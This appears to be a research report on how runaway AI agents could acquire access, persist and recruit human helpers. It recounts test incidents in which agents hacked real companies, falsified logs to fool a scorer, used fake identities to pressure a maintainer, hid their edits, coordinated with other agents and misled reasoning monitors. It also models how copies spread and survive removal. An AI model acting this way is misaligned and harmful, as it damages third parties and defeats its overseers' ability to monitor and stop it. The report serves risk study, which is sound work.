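Agents falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts in the investigation, at least 96 of them, so that the record showed one command when the computer had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious attempts, meant to fool the scoring program rather than people. The agents did not try to change the record of their reasoning, and the investigators relied largely on that record to learn what the agents were attempting. Larger or subtler falsifications would have been harder to spot, so 7 per cent is a minimum.

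OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. This match is the best evidence in the case because no single party controlled both sets of records, so falsifying one transcript could not have hidden it. An agent's log is weak evidence if the agent can change what goes into it.

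The investigation had other weaknesses. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier warnings, the later break-ins to OpenAI's systems or the clean-up. They estimate their data covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but it could remove confidential details from their report. They say it removed nothing important beyond the cuts they mark.

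Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the attackers, to read them. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they were not confident they would have noticed. These problems seem unlikely to have much affected the count of agents and messages, but the account of motives depends much more on the model's judgement.

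### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth, which the first search had missed. In all four, Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

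The case Anthropic later judged most serious involved Claude Mythos 5. The agent set out to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. It needed an account, which it took to require a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, but got no money. It then got the account using a free service. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, and 15 outside systems installed it in that time. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked credentials that the agent used to get into the company's database.

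Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. Over four runs, it obtained the company's credentials, accessed several hundred rows of customer or other production data, and deleted some records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the situation. In the fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

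None of these agents met much resistance. Anthropic was able to contact two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so most of the damage was done long before anyone investigated.

Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as bad as these four.

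### The incident at the AI Security Institute

On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

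In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It had also left messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for using its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them.

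AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began. It found no resulting harm, and the agents had not tried to get into the institute's other systems. However, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and its general network security caught the agent afterwards.

### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement brief and vague. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reports in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* that the model also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026), which reports that the testing company Irregular had accidentally given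 the model internet access.

Irregular had also built the tests in Anthropic's four incidents. On 29 July, it told OpenAI about another incident, in which OpenAI's models mistakenly had internet access and the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to an article that Willison (2026) quotes.

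This makes nine incidents, counting Google's three victims as one. Seven of the nine happened in tests from one supplier, so together they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated failures would be. They show that several developers' models will attack a real system they come across, but they are little evidence of how often models can reach such a system. The Hugging Face case is different because OpenAI's agent found its own way onto the internet, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

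### What the agents gained

The table compares the nine incidents. It leaves out the computers and models that the testers provided. A dash marks a resource not mentioned in the accounts above.

| Incident | Computing power | Money | Credentials | Persistence | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, May to July | 41 Hugging Face servers and a Modal customer's workspace | – | 14 exposed user credentials, then production and administrator credentials | 22 administrator accounts, and keys that later agents reused | Considered emailing a dataset's owner, but other agents objected |
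| Claude Mythos 5 | Its code ran on 15 outside systems | Tried to get some and failed | A security company's | Package online for about an hour | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's systems | – | The company's | – | – |
| Anthropic's research model | One company's application | – | The company's | None, because it stopped | – |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Outside systems | – | – | – | – |
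| AISI's tests, July | – | – | Accounts it had opened under fake identities | Accounts and files that later agents reused | Asked a maintainer for approval, who refused |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | One company's systems | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | One real website | – | – | – | – |
| Google's Gemini, May | Three companies' systems | – | Passwords in one case | – | – |

Access that was already within reach seems to have mattered in these incidents, and none of the agents had to pay to get started. OpenAI's agents began with a login that the company had given them for ordinary work, then used credentials that strangers had left in public. Seven other incidents needed an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake, and AISI's needed one that AISI had opened on purpose.

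The rates at AISI and Anthropic also suggest that what testers leave within an agent's reach makes a large difference. Agents went beyond their task in 8 per cent of AISI's runs, but Anthropic's first search found only six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed and many of Anthropic's runs may never have had a working connection.

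The second half of the pattern is much less certain. These incidents did involve money, which the testers were spending. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and let many run for days. The investigators alone used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI gave them free, to read what a small fraction of those agents had written. The runs were also short, and an agent whose run ends before the bill arrives never has to pay it. At the rental price of a server for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 34-hour run would have cost less than $3,000.

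These were also hacking tests, which reward breaking in and give an agent no reason to earn money. If agents had a budget and had to keep a service online for a month, they might run short of money before anything else. The incidents are good evidence about an inside agent's first few days, but they provide very little evidence about a renting or self-hosting agent in its second month.

Mythos 5's search for money is the only direct evidence, and it supports the view that identity is a bigger obstacle than income. The agent sought money to buy a phone number, which it planned to use as proof that it was an ordinary customer. But the check was so weak that the agent needed neither. A company renting out a $63,000-a-month server would presumably require more proof.

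### Cases that nobody found

All nine incidents were discovered in tests run by large companies or a government institute. These organisations keep full transcripts and have the resources to search millions of them. A small firm whose agent broke into a supplier's systems might have no transcript, and the supplier might never notice the break-in. Two of Anthropic's victims didn't notice theirs. The true number is therefore probably higher, though nobody can say by how much.

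Several of the discoveries also depended on earlier disclosures. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed its case, and OpenAI made the connection partly because Hugging Face had gone public. If Hugging Face had not gone public, OpenAI would still have found its own compromised servers through the July alert, but Anthropic might not have searched when it did.

The same selection makes ordinary use look more dangerous than it is. The testers had switched off safeguards that released models normally have and had asked the models to attack something. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Anthropic expects the behaviour to be unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Neither company can check everything other people do with its models, so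 these are reasonable expectations more than measurements.

### A warning shot or bad containment?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", meaning that capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through forbidden channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. AISI writes that it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

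Sceptics, including many security practitioners and Loughborough University's expert, attribute the incidents to poor containment of tools that were doing their assigned task. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) made a political version of this argument, calling such misconfigurations unacceptable and asking for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Some commentators even wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt, according to Out-Law. That is hard to believe of a case that the victim announced first and that led OpenAI to pause training on its latest models.

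In July Anthropic's view was close to that of the sceptics. It described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and its reasons for doing so are the best evidence in this dispute.

Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from several points and changed the model's input. At one point, stronger signs of the real internet raised the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. The only change that made it abandon its original plan in every replay was a line of output stating that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry on in 22 per cent of replays. A reminder to stay within the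 task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the most recent input, but only 40 per cent of the time three steps later.

Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let it continue. Its reasoning could also mislead people and monitors. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the incident because it relied on the model's claim that nothing real was at stake.

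In the other cases, too, agents behaved in ways that an open connection can't explain. OpenAI's instructions told its agents which method to use, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined the attack. A few refused, so the model could refuse. At AISI, some tasks were faulty and seemed impossible to solve fairly, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

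The sceptics are right that better containment would have prevented most of the harm. Seven of the nine incidents would not have happened if Irregular's tests had been properly sealed. But better containment would not have made the models less willing to attack, and OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that the company had tried to seal. Newer models show some signs of improvement. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer Claude models.

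While trying to pass a test, the agents collected administrator accounts, spare keys and other people's servers. They did not do this to become hard to stop. An agent with a difficult task might therefore leave behind much of the access that a runaway AI would look for, even if it had no interest in its own survival.

Agents outside laboratories may soon have similar opportunities to pass things on to one another. Matthew Green, whom Willison also quotes, imagines the same setup with email and office chat in place of the shared server, and people's personal assistants in place of the test agents. He thinks this would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. Personal assistants would normally run with the safeguards that these tests left off, but they would also have their owners' passwords from the start.

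## What do ordinary break-ins show about credentials and persistence?

The agents of 2026 left spare keys and accounts behind in only a handful of tests, but human intruders do so in many real break-ins every year. Investigators publish statistics on how these intruders got in, how long they stayed and who noticed them. These statistics give a rough estimate of how long an AI's unauthorised access might last.

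### How intruders get in and how long they stay

Roughly one break-in in ten starts with stolen credentials. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries and attributes 13 per cent to stolen credentials and 31 per cent to software flaws. Credentials were the most common starting point a year earlier, although Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes part of the fall to a change in Verizon's method. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for the victims, has a smaller sample but knows its cases in more detail. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the share at 9 per cent for 2025, down from 16 per cent in 2024.

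Both figures count only the first step of a break-in, so they understate the role of credentials. An intruder often enters through a software flaw and then collects passwords and keys inside. Credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). In many of the data thefts Mandiant investigated, intruders took credentials that would help them keep or extend their access. A victim therefore has to replace passwords and keys even if the intruder didn't use one to get in.

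Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Mandiant reported a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024 but down from 416 in 2011. Dwell time depended heavily on who noticed the intruder first.

| Who revealed the break-in | Share of cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or tools | 52% | 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 days |
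| The intruder, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

An AI trying to stay in operation would have no reason to send a ransom note. If we leave out the break-ins that were discovered through ransom notes, outsiders account for about 40 per cent of discoveries. That is worrying if the AI is inside a developer's network, because outsiders can't see into the network and would notice the AI only once it had touched something of theirs.

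Victims discovered 41.5 per cent of the intrusions within a week, but 11.6 per cent lasted more than six months. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Koreans who had used false or stolen identities to get hired as remote IT workers. Both groups wanted to stay unnoticed, so 122 days is probably a better starting estimate for an AI with the same aim than the overall median of 14 days. A careless AI would presumably be found sooner. The remote workers are the closer match to an AI agent working inside an organisation, since their employers had given them much of their access.

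Long intrusions can also outlast the logs that record them. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, while cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, lasted 393 days on average, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). By then, the victim can no longer find out how the intruder got in, so it can't be sure it has closed every way back in.

These published dwell times could be too short because they leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet. They could also be too long, because companies that catch an intruder within an hour may not need to hire Mandiant.

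### Keys that belong to programs

Programs have credentials too. A machine credential is a key that one program sends to another, like the token that lets the dental practice's agent queue payments at the bank. Nobody types it in, so the usual second check, a code sent to someone's phone, doesn't apply. It often works until somebody cancels it, and programmers tend to paste copies of it into their code.

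Many of those copies end up in public. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. About 1.28 million were for AI services. If a renting agent stole one of these, it could use somebody else's account, at the owner's expense, until the owner questioned the bill.

Owners often leave leaked keys working. GitGuardian retested a set of keys it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025, and 64 per cent still worked a year later, so owners cancelled fewer than one in ten of the remaining keys during that year. Keys that still work after the first few months may do so because nobody is looking after them.

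GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but academic researchers found a similar problem on websites. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about ten million sites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. The keys had been public for 12 months on average. The researchers then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, half of the keys had disappeared from the pages, but only about 26 per cent had stopped working. Removing a key from a page doesn't help much, because anyone who copied it earlier can still use it. After nearly six months, 56 per cent still worked.

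According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the main reason is that replacing a key can cause an outage. Every program that uses the old key stops working until someone gives it the new one, and there may be no list of those programs. If the dental practice's booking site and payroll shared a key with its agent, cancelling the key to stop the agent would also stop the booking site and payroll. Demir and colleagues also suggest less worrying reasons. Some owners may have thought that deleting the key from the page was enough, and some keys may have been no longer in use or able only to read public data.

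Owners revoke some keys quickly. In the same two weeks, they revoked 55 per cent of the keys for Amazon's cloud service, but only one key each for the messaging service Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly. Verizon's 2025 report put the median time to fix a secret leaked on GitHub at 94 days, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). That figure is hard to reconcile with 64 per cent still working after at least three years, unless it mostly covers companies that were already looking for leaks. Even 94 days may be too slow. Security Point Break reports that, among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had the leak within the 95 days before the attack.

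The GitHub keys that Demir and colleagues found each gave access to between zero and 3,496 code repositories. A bank that regulators consider critical to the world's financial system had a key that opened several of its cloud services, including the one that stores other secrets. Cancelling that key would not have been enough if somebody had already used it to copy those secrets.

### What survives a clean-up

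Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which does the serious damage. Mandiant reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A victim who removes the first group's software may leave the second group's in place. Similarly, OpenAI's clean-up in July 2026 left key material that later agents could use.

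Some footholds also survive the standard repairs. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of its own findings (Kutscher, 2026), describes intruders who install the BRICKSTORM malware on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. The malware routinely survives restarts and clean-ups, and the equipment stores so little data that investigators struggle to confirm the intruder was ever present.

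Defenders face a larger version of the same problem with botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Three botnets show what can happen after defenders act against thousands of copies of the malware at once.

Emotet was a botnet whose operators rented out access to its victims' computers. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities from eight countries took over its several hundred servers in January 2021 and redirected the infected machines to servers under the authorities' control. In April they used that control to uninstall Emotet from the infected computers, but it returned in November. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), a separate botnet called TrickBot installed new copies on machines it already controlled. Trend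 Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who think the criminals behind the Conti ransomware encouraged the comeback because they had relied on Emotet to get into their victims' systems. The follow-up operation in which police and prosecutors acted against TrickBot did not come until May 2024, according to Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024).

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, came closest of the three to being taken down permanently. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses every day, and the worm's owners needed to register only one of them to send it orders. A group of companies and researchers registered or blocked all the addresses each day, but made small errors twice in March 2009. Each time, the owners regained part of the network and updated it. The new version tried to use 50,000 addresses a day,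 but the owners eventually lost control and abandoned the botnet.

Six years later, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, still counted nearly a million machines infected with Conficker. In the median country, the number fell by 37 per cent a year. National centres set up to help people clean their computers made no visible difference. The researchers suspect that some internet providers ignored the infections because Conficker no longer seemed dangerous. Ignoring them was probably a mistake, because a machine open to one infection is often open to others. About 15 per cent of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more serious botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records, although the overlap was only 6 per cent when the researchers compared the two day by day.

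Mozi is malware that infects routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program that removed the malware and took its place. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, although many people thought the program had finished Mozi. An earlier study's average for 2022 was not much higher, at 17,000. Nobody seemed to be running Mozi in 2025. The devices passed round the same five sets of instructions throughout the study, and the newest flaw they exploited dated from 2022.

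The outcomes differed because the copies depended on their operators to different degrees. Conficker's machines needed orders, so they did little while defenders kept them cut off. Police could remove Emotet's copies because they also took orders, but its operators had allies with separate access to victims. Mozi's devices didn't need an operator, because each one carried the malware, looked for new victims and shared contacts with the others.

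Agents that all rented a model from one provider would resemble Conficker. The provider could cut them all off by refusing their requests, but would have to keep refusing whenever they tried a new account. Self-hosting agents would resemble Mozi, because each copy would have its own model and could decide for itself what to do next. Cutting the copies off from one another would not make them harmless, so people would have to remove them, and removal failed with both Conficker and Mozi.

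### The arithmetic of spread and removal

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast people remove them. Call the number of new copies that each copy makes per day *b*, and the rate at which people remove copies *d*. If both stay constant, the expected number of copies after *t* days is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d) × t)

Suppose there are 100 copies, each makes 0.10 new copies a day, and people remove them at a rate of 0.15 a day. After 14 days, about 50 are left, because 100 × e^(−0.7) = 49.7. If the two rates are swapped, there are about 201 after the same period. With the original rates, the expected number takes three months to fall to one. Conficker shrank by 37 per cent a year, and at that rate a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one.

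Dwell times give a rough value for the removal rate, *d*. If people found half of all copies within 14 days, and every copy was equally easy to find on every day, *d* would be about 0.05 per day. Each copy would have to make only one successor every 20 days to keep the population steady. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour per copy, so the supply of suitable machines would limit growth.

But copies are evidently much safer in some hiding places than in others. If intrusions were removed at a constant rate, with a median duration of 14 days, only about one in 8,000 would last longer than six months. In Mandiant's cases, about one in nine did. As people remove copies, those in the safer places make up a growing share of what remains.

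Mozi shows that fast removal may not be enough. Half of the infections that Mohammed and colleagues tracked lasted no more than about ten hours, but the total stayed roughly the same because new infections replaced the old ones. In the formula, *b* and *d* were both high and nearly equal. Some of the new infections may have been reinfections of devices whose flaw nobody had fixed. Fixing the devices would have lowered *b* and done more good than removing copies faster.

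Defenders can also try to remove every copy in one operation, as the police did with Emotet. Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of finding each of 100 copies, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives.

Real searches are not independent. If copies use the same hosting company or leave the same traces in logs, people will tend to find or miss them together. The table shows four situations in which the average chance of finding a copy is 99 per cent and one copy survives on average.

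| Chance of finding each of the 100 copies | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 99% for each, independently | 63% |
| 99% for the whole group, which people find or miss together | 1% |
| 100% for 95 copies, and 80% for each of the other five | 67% |
| 100% for 99 copies, and zero for the last one | 100% |

An average success rate is therefore a very poor guide to whether an operation will remove every copy. In the second situation the operation almost always does, but if it fails, all 100 copies are still running. In the last two, removing the easy copies faster or with more effort doesn't help, because the survivors are on machines that the operation covers badly or not at all. Emotet returned through such machines, which TrickBot controlled. Where nobody removes copies, a population in which each copy makes 0.10 new copies a day doubles every week, no matter how quickly people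 remove copies elsewhere.

A survivor doesn't always lead to a comeback. If people keep removing copies faster than new ones are made, its descendants will eventually die out. If the rates are swapped, so that *b* is 0.15 and *d* is 0.10, the descendants of a single copy still have a two-in-three chance of dying out (*d* divided by *b*), because people may happen to remove the first few before they multiply. The operation in the first row of the table would then have about a 28 per cent chance of leading to a lasting comeback, compared with the 63 per cent chance of leaving a survivor. This assumes that people keep searching after the operation. If they think they have succeeded and stop, *d* falls to zero and any survivor that can still copy itself will probably start the population growing again.

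### How far the comparison with malware goes

Malware can be small enough to run on a home router, as Mozi is, while a leading open-weight model needs a server with at least eight advanced chips. An AI that depended on such servers could spread to far fewer machines than Mozi can, which would lower *b*. It would also be easier to remove, because a company would soon notice the loss of an expensive server, while the owner of an infected router may never notice the infection.

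People would also probably try harder to remove a runaway AI than they did to remove Conficker. Conficker lingered partly because it had stopped doing anything, and few internet providers would be as calm about a runaway AI. But an AI that stayed quiet might also be ignored, especially if it paid its hosting bills on time.

Unlike malware, an AI might be able to adapt. Mozi kept exploiting the same old flaws while Mohammed and colleagues watched it, and it could not have invented a new way to spread when its old ones stopped working. An agent might try something else, as OpenAI's agents did when they replaced their erased message board. If the copies that survived a clean-up changed their methods, the removal rate would fall just when defenders thought they were winning, and the formula with constant rates would make the AI seem easier to stop than it was.

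Malware differs less from an AI agent than it may seem, because its human authors adapt it. Conficker's owners responded to each defence with a new version for as long as they could reach the infected machines. According to Eurojust, Emotet was built to change its own code to avoid antivirus programs. Some newer malware queries language models while it runs, although Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. An AI agent could change its plans without an author, so it wouldn't need a line of communication to one that defenders could cut.

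That ability needs a capable model, so the AI would again depend on hardware or a provider. If a model could run on household devices and still find new ways to spread, malware's record would be the best guide to it. The replicators that Zhou and Freeman expect would come closest, but their small models would probably adapt less well than the agents of 2026, which ran on some of the world's best models.

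## What would it need people for?

An AI that had its own model, hardware and money would still run into a few jobs that software can't do alone:

- **Appearing in person.** Some employers and banks want to see a face, take a fingerprint or watch someone hand over a passport.
- **Signing as a legal person.** A lease, an employment contract or an agreement to rent an expensive server needs a human or a company behind it, and somebody has to register the company.
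- **Handling hardware.** Someone has to install servers, replace broken parts and plug in a cable that someone else has unplugged.
- **Vouching for the AI.** Inside an organisation, a colleague may have to confirm that an unfamiliar account is legitimate or that an odd log entry is harmless.

An AI could get some of this without recruiting anyone. A rented server comes with technicians who will replace a failed chip for any customer who pays, so a self-hosting agent that rents its hardware mainly needs a name on the contract. A renting agent may not need anyone once its accounts are open. The inside agent already has its developer's staff looking after the machines, and only needs them not to object.

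The people who might help an AI differ in what they know and why they help. Deceived helpers don't realise what they are helping. Paid helpers do it for the money, whether or not they know what they are helping. Persuaded helpers have come to believe, after dealing with the AI, that it should keep running. Willing helpers release or shelter an AI by their own choice, perhaps out of curiosity or conviction. One person can fit several of these descriptions, as many people in the court cases below do.

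### Americans who hosted laptops for North Korea

The best evidence about paid and deceived helpers comes from schemes in which North Korean IT workers have for years taken remote jobs at American firms under false or stolen identities. The workers are skilled, work from far away and can't apply as themselves, which is roughly the position an AI would be in. The US Treasury says the schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

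They depend on people in the United States. Employers send a new remote worker a laptop, so someone has to receive it at an American address and keep it running. Prosecutors call a house full of these machines a laptop farm. The largest case below comes from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The second and third come from the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* and *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, respectively. The last two both come from the department's May 2026 announcement, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

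| Helpers | American firms | Scheme's revenue | Helpers' pay | Helpers' share | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | $17.1 million | $176,850 | 1% | 102 months |
| Two men named Wang and four others | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | 14% | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | – | $1.28 million | $59,347 | 5% | 12 months for Travis |
| Knoot | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% | 18 months |
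| Prince | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 | 9% | 18 months |

The shares are approximate because some recorded payments are minimums and Prince had accomplices, but help was still cheap. Phagnasay earned at least $3,450 for lending his name, and a judge then ordered him to forfeit $681,926.

For that money, helpers did most of the tasks listed above as ones software can't do. Travis, then a serving soldier, and the other two men in his case let overseas workers use their identities to get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, and to open bank accounts. The Wangs registered companies that had no employees or business, and the companies' accounts received millions of dollars from the victims.

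The employers also helped, without knowing it, by shipping the laptops, issuing the passwords and paying the wages. One paid helper in Arizona was enough for the scheme to deceive 309 firms, so deceived helpers may well far outnumber paid ones in any scheme of this kind.

Paid helpers can be deceived as well. Fortune (2025) reports that Chapman, who pleaded guilty to conspiracy, told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved. A person can know a job is dishonest and still be wrong about who it is for. An AI's helpers might think they were working for, say, a man abroad with visa trouble.

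### How long the arrangements lasted

In several of these cases, a search of someone's home was decisive. Agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023 and took more than 90 laptops, along with notes that matched each one to a company and a stolen identity. A search in August 2023 ended Knoot's part after about 13 months. The Wangs' scheme ran from about 2021 until October 2024, when officers searched eight places in three states. Prince's scheme lasted four years.

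The announcements rarely explain what first made anyone suspicious. That would be the most useful fact for guessing how long an AI's helper might go unnoticed.

Prosecutions haven't ended the schemes. In September 2026, officers searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). They had raided nearly 30 laptop farms across 16 states the year before. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that fourteen people now face charges in an alleged scheme that collected about $3 million from more than 70 companies. The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped with the operation, expects the effect to be limited and mostly local.

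Together, the schemes in the table and the alleged one earned about $28 million over several years. That is under 4 per cent of what the Treasury says North Korea made in 2024 alone. Some of the rest comes from other countries, but much of it probably involves people nobody has caught.

The Wangs' scheme brought in at least $1.3 million a year, which on paper would be enough for an AI to buy a server for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs about $760,000. A salary would also spare an agent from having to find hundreds of freelance jobs a month. But the North Koreans earned their salaries by doing the work, often for long periods, and nobody has published a trial in which an agent held a job for months without its employer knowing what it was. They also had a government to organise their helpers. The cases are good evidence that people will lend their names and homes to a stranger for small sums, but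 weaker evidence that an AI could run the whole operation.

### Websites where agents hire people

An agent can find people to work for it without seeking out criminals. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents offer people money for tasks in the physical world. The founders' pitch on Y Combinator, *RentAHuman*, lists things agents still can't do, such as picking up supplies or photographing the inside of a shop. The website's page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

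There is much less work than that suggests. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings and found that 676 were labelled "human" and only 72 "agent". The site had about a thousand profiles for every listing in that sample. The founder, Alexander Liteplo, agrees that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. One of them, a Hungarian artist, paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them.

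Nobody can check the labels from public data, though. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reported an earlier count of 303 listings, 99 of which had arrived through channels meant for software. All 99 were marked as coming from a human. A person can use those channels too, so they don't prove that an AI acted alone, but a worker on the site had no reliable way to tell whether one had. The median offer was $25.

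Few of those offers clearly led to work. The site marked 37 of the 303 as completed, and 35 of those 37 showed no worker in any of the available positions. Some work may have gone unrecorded, but the people on the site still look more like people waiting for jobs than a workforce directed by AI.

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco is a more convincing and more open case of an AI managing people. The agent Luna briefed its painters by phone and paid them when they finished. When a job applicant asked why Luna's webcam was off, Luna explained that it was an AI, Blockworks reports. Luna later hired two full-time staff. Their formal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. If Andon Labs switched Luna off, the staff would lose their manager but keep their employer, so they would have little reason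 to resist.

### Can an AI talk people into it?

Conversations with AI change people's minds, at least in surveys. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The average conversation moved agreement with a political statement by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and they estimated that the most persuasive set-up would move it by about 16.

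Larger models persuade better, but the UK AI Security Institute found that training a model specifically to persuade helped more than making it bigger. Small open models trained this way could rival much larger ones. An AI limited to modest hardware might therefore keep more of its persuasive ability than of its other skills. The same methods tended to make models less accurate, which could matter over a long relationship, since a helper has time to notice false claims.

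None of this shows that people would break rules for an AI. Survey respondents risk nothing by moving a slider, while a person who hides a server from the police could lose their job or their freedom. The closest thing to a field test is the UK institute's incident of July 2026, in which a software maintainer resisted an agent's fake identities, but one refusal is weak evidence either way.

Attachment might move people more than argument. In the institute's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, including 8 per cent who did so every week and 4 per cent every day. The institute also watched a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers artificial companions. The forum normally got about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage the rate rose more than thirtyfold, and many people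 described anxiety, restlessness or trouble sleeping.

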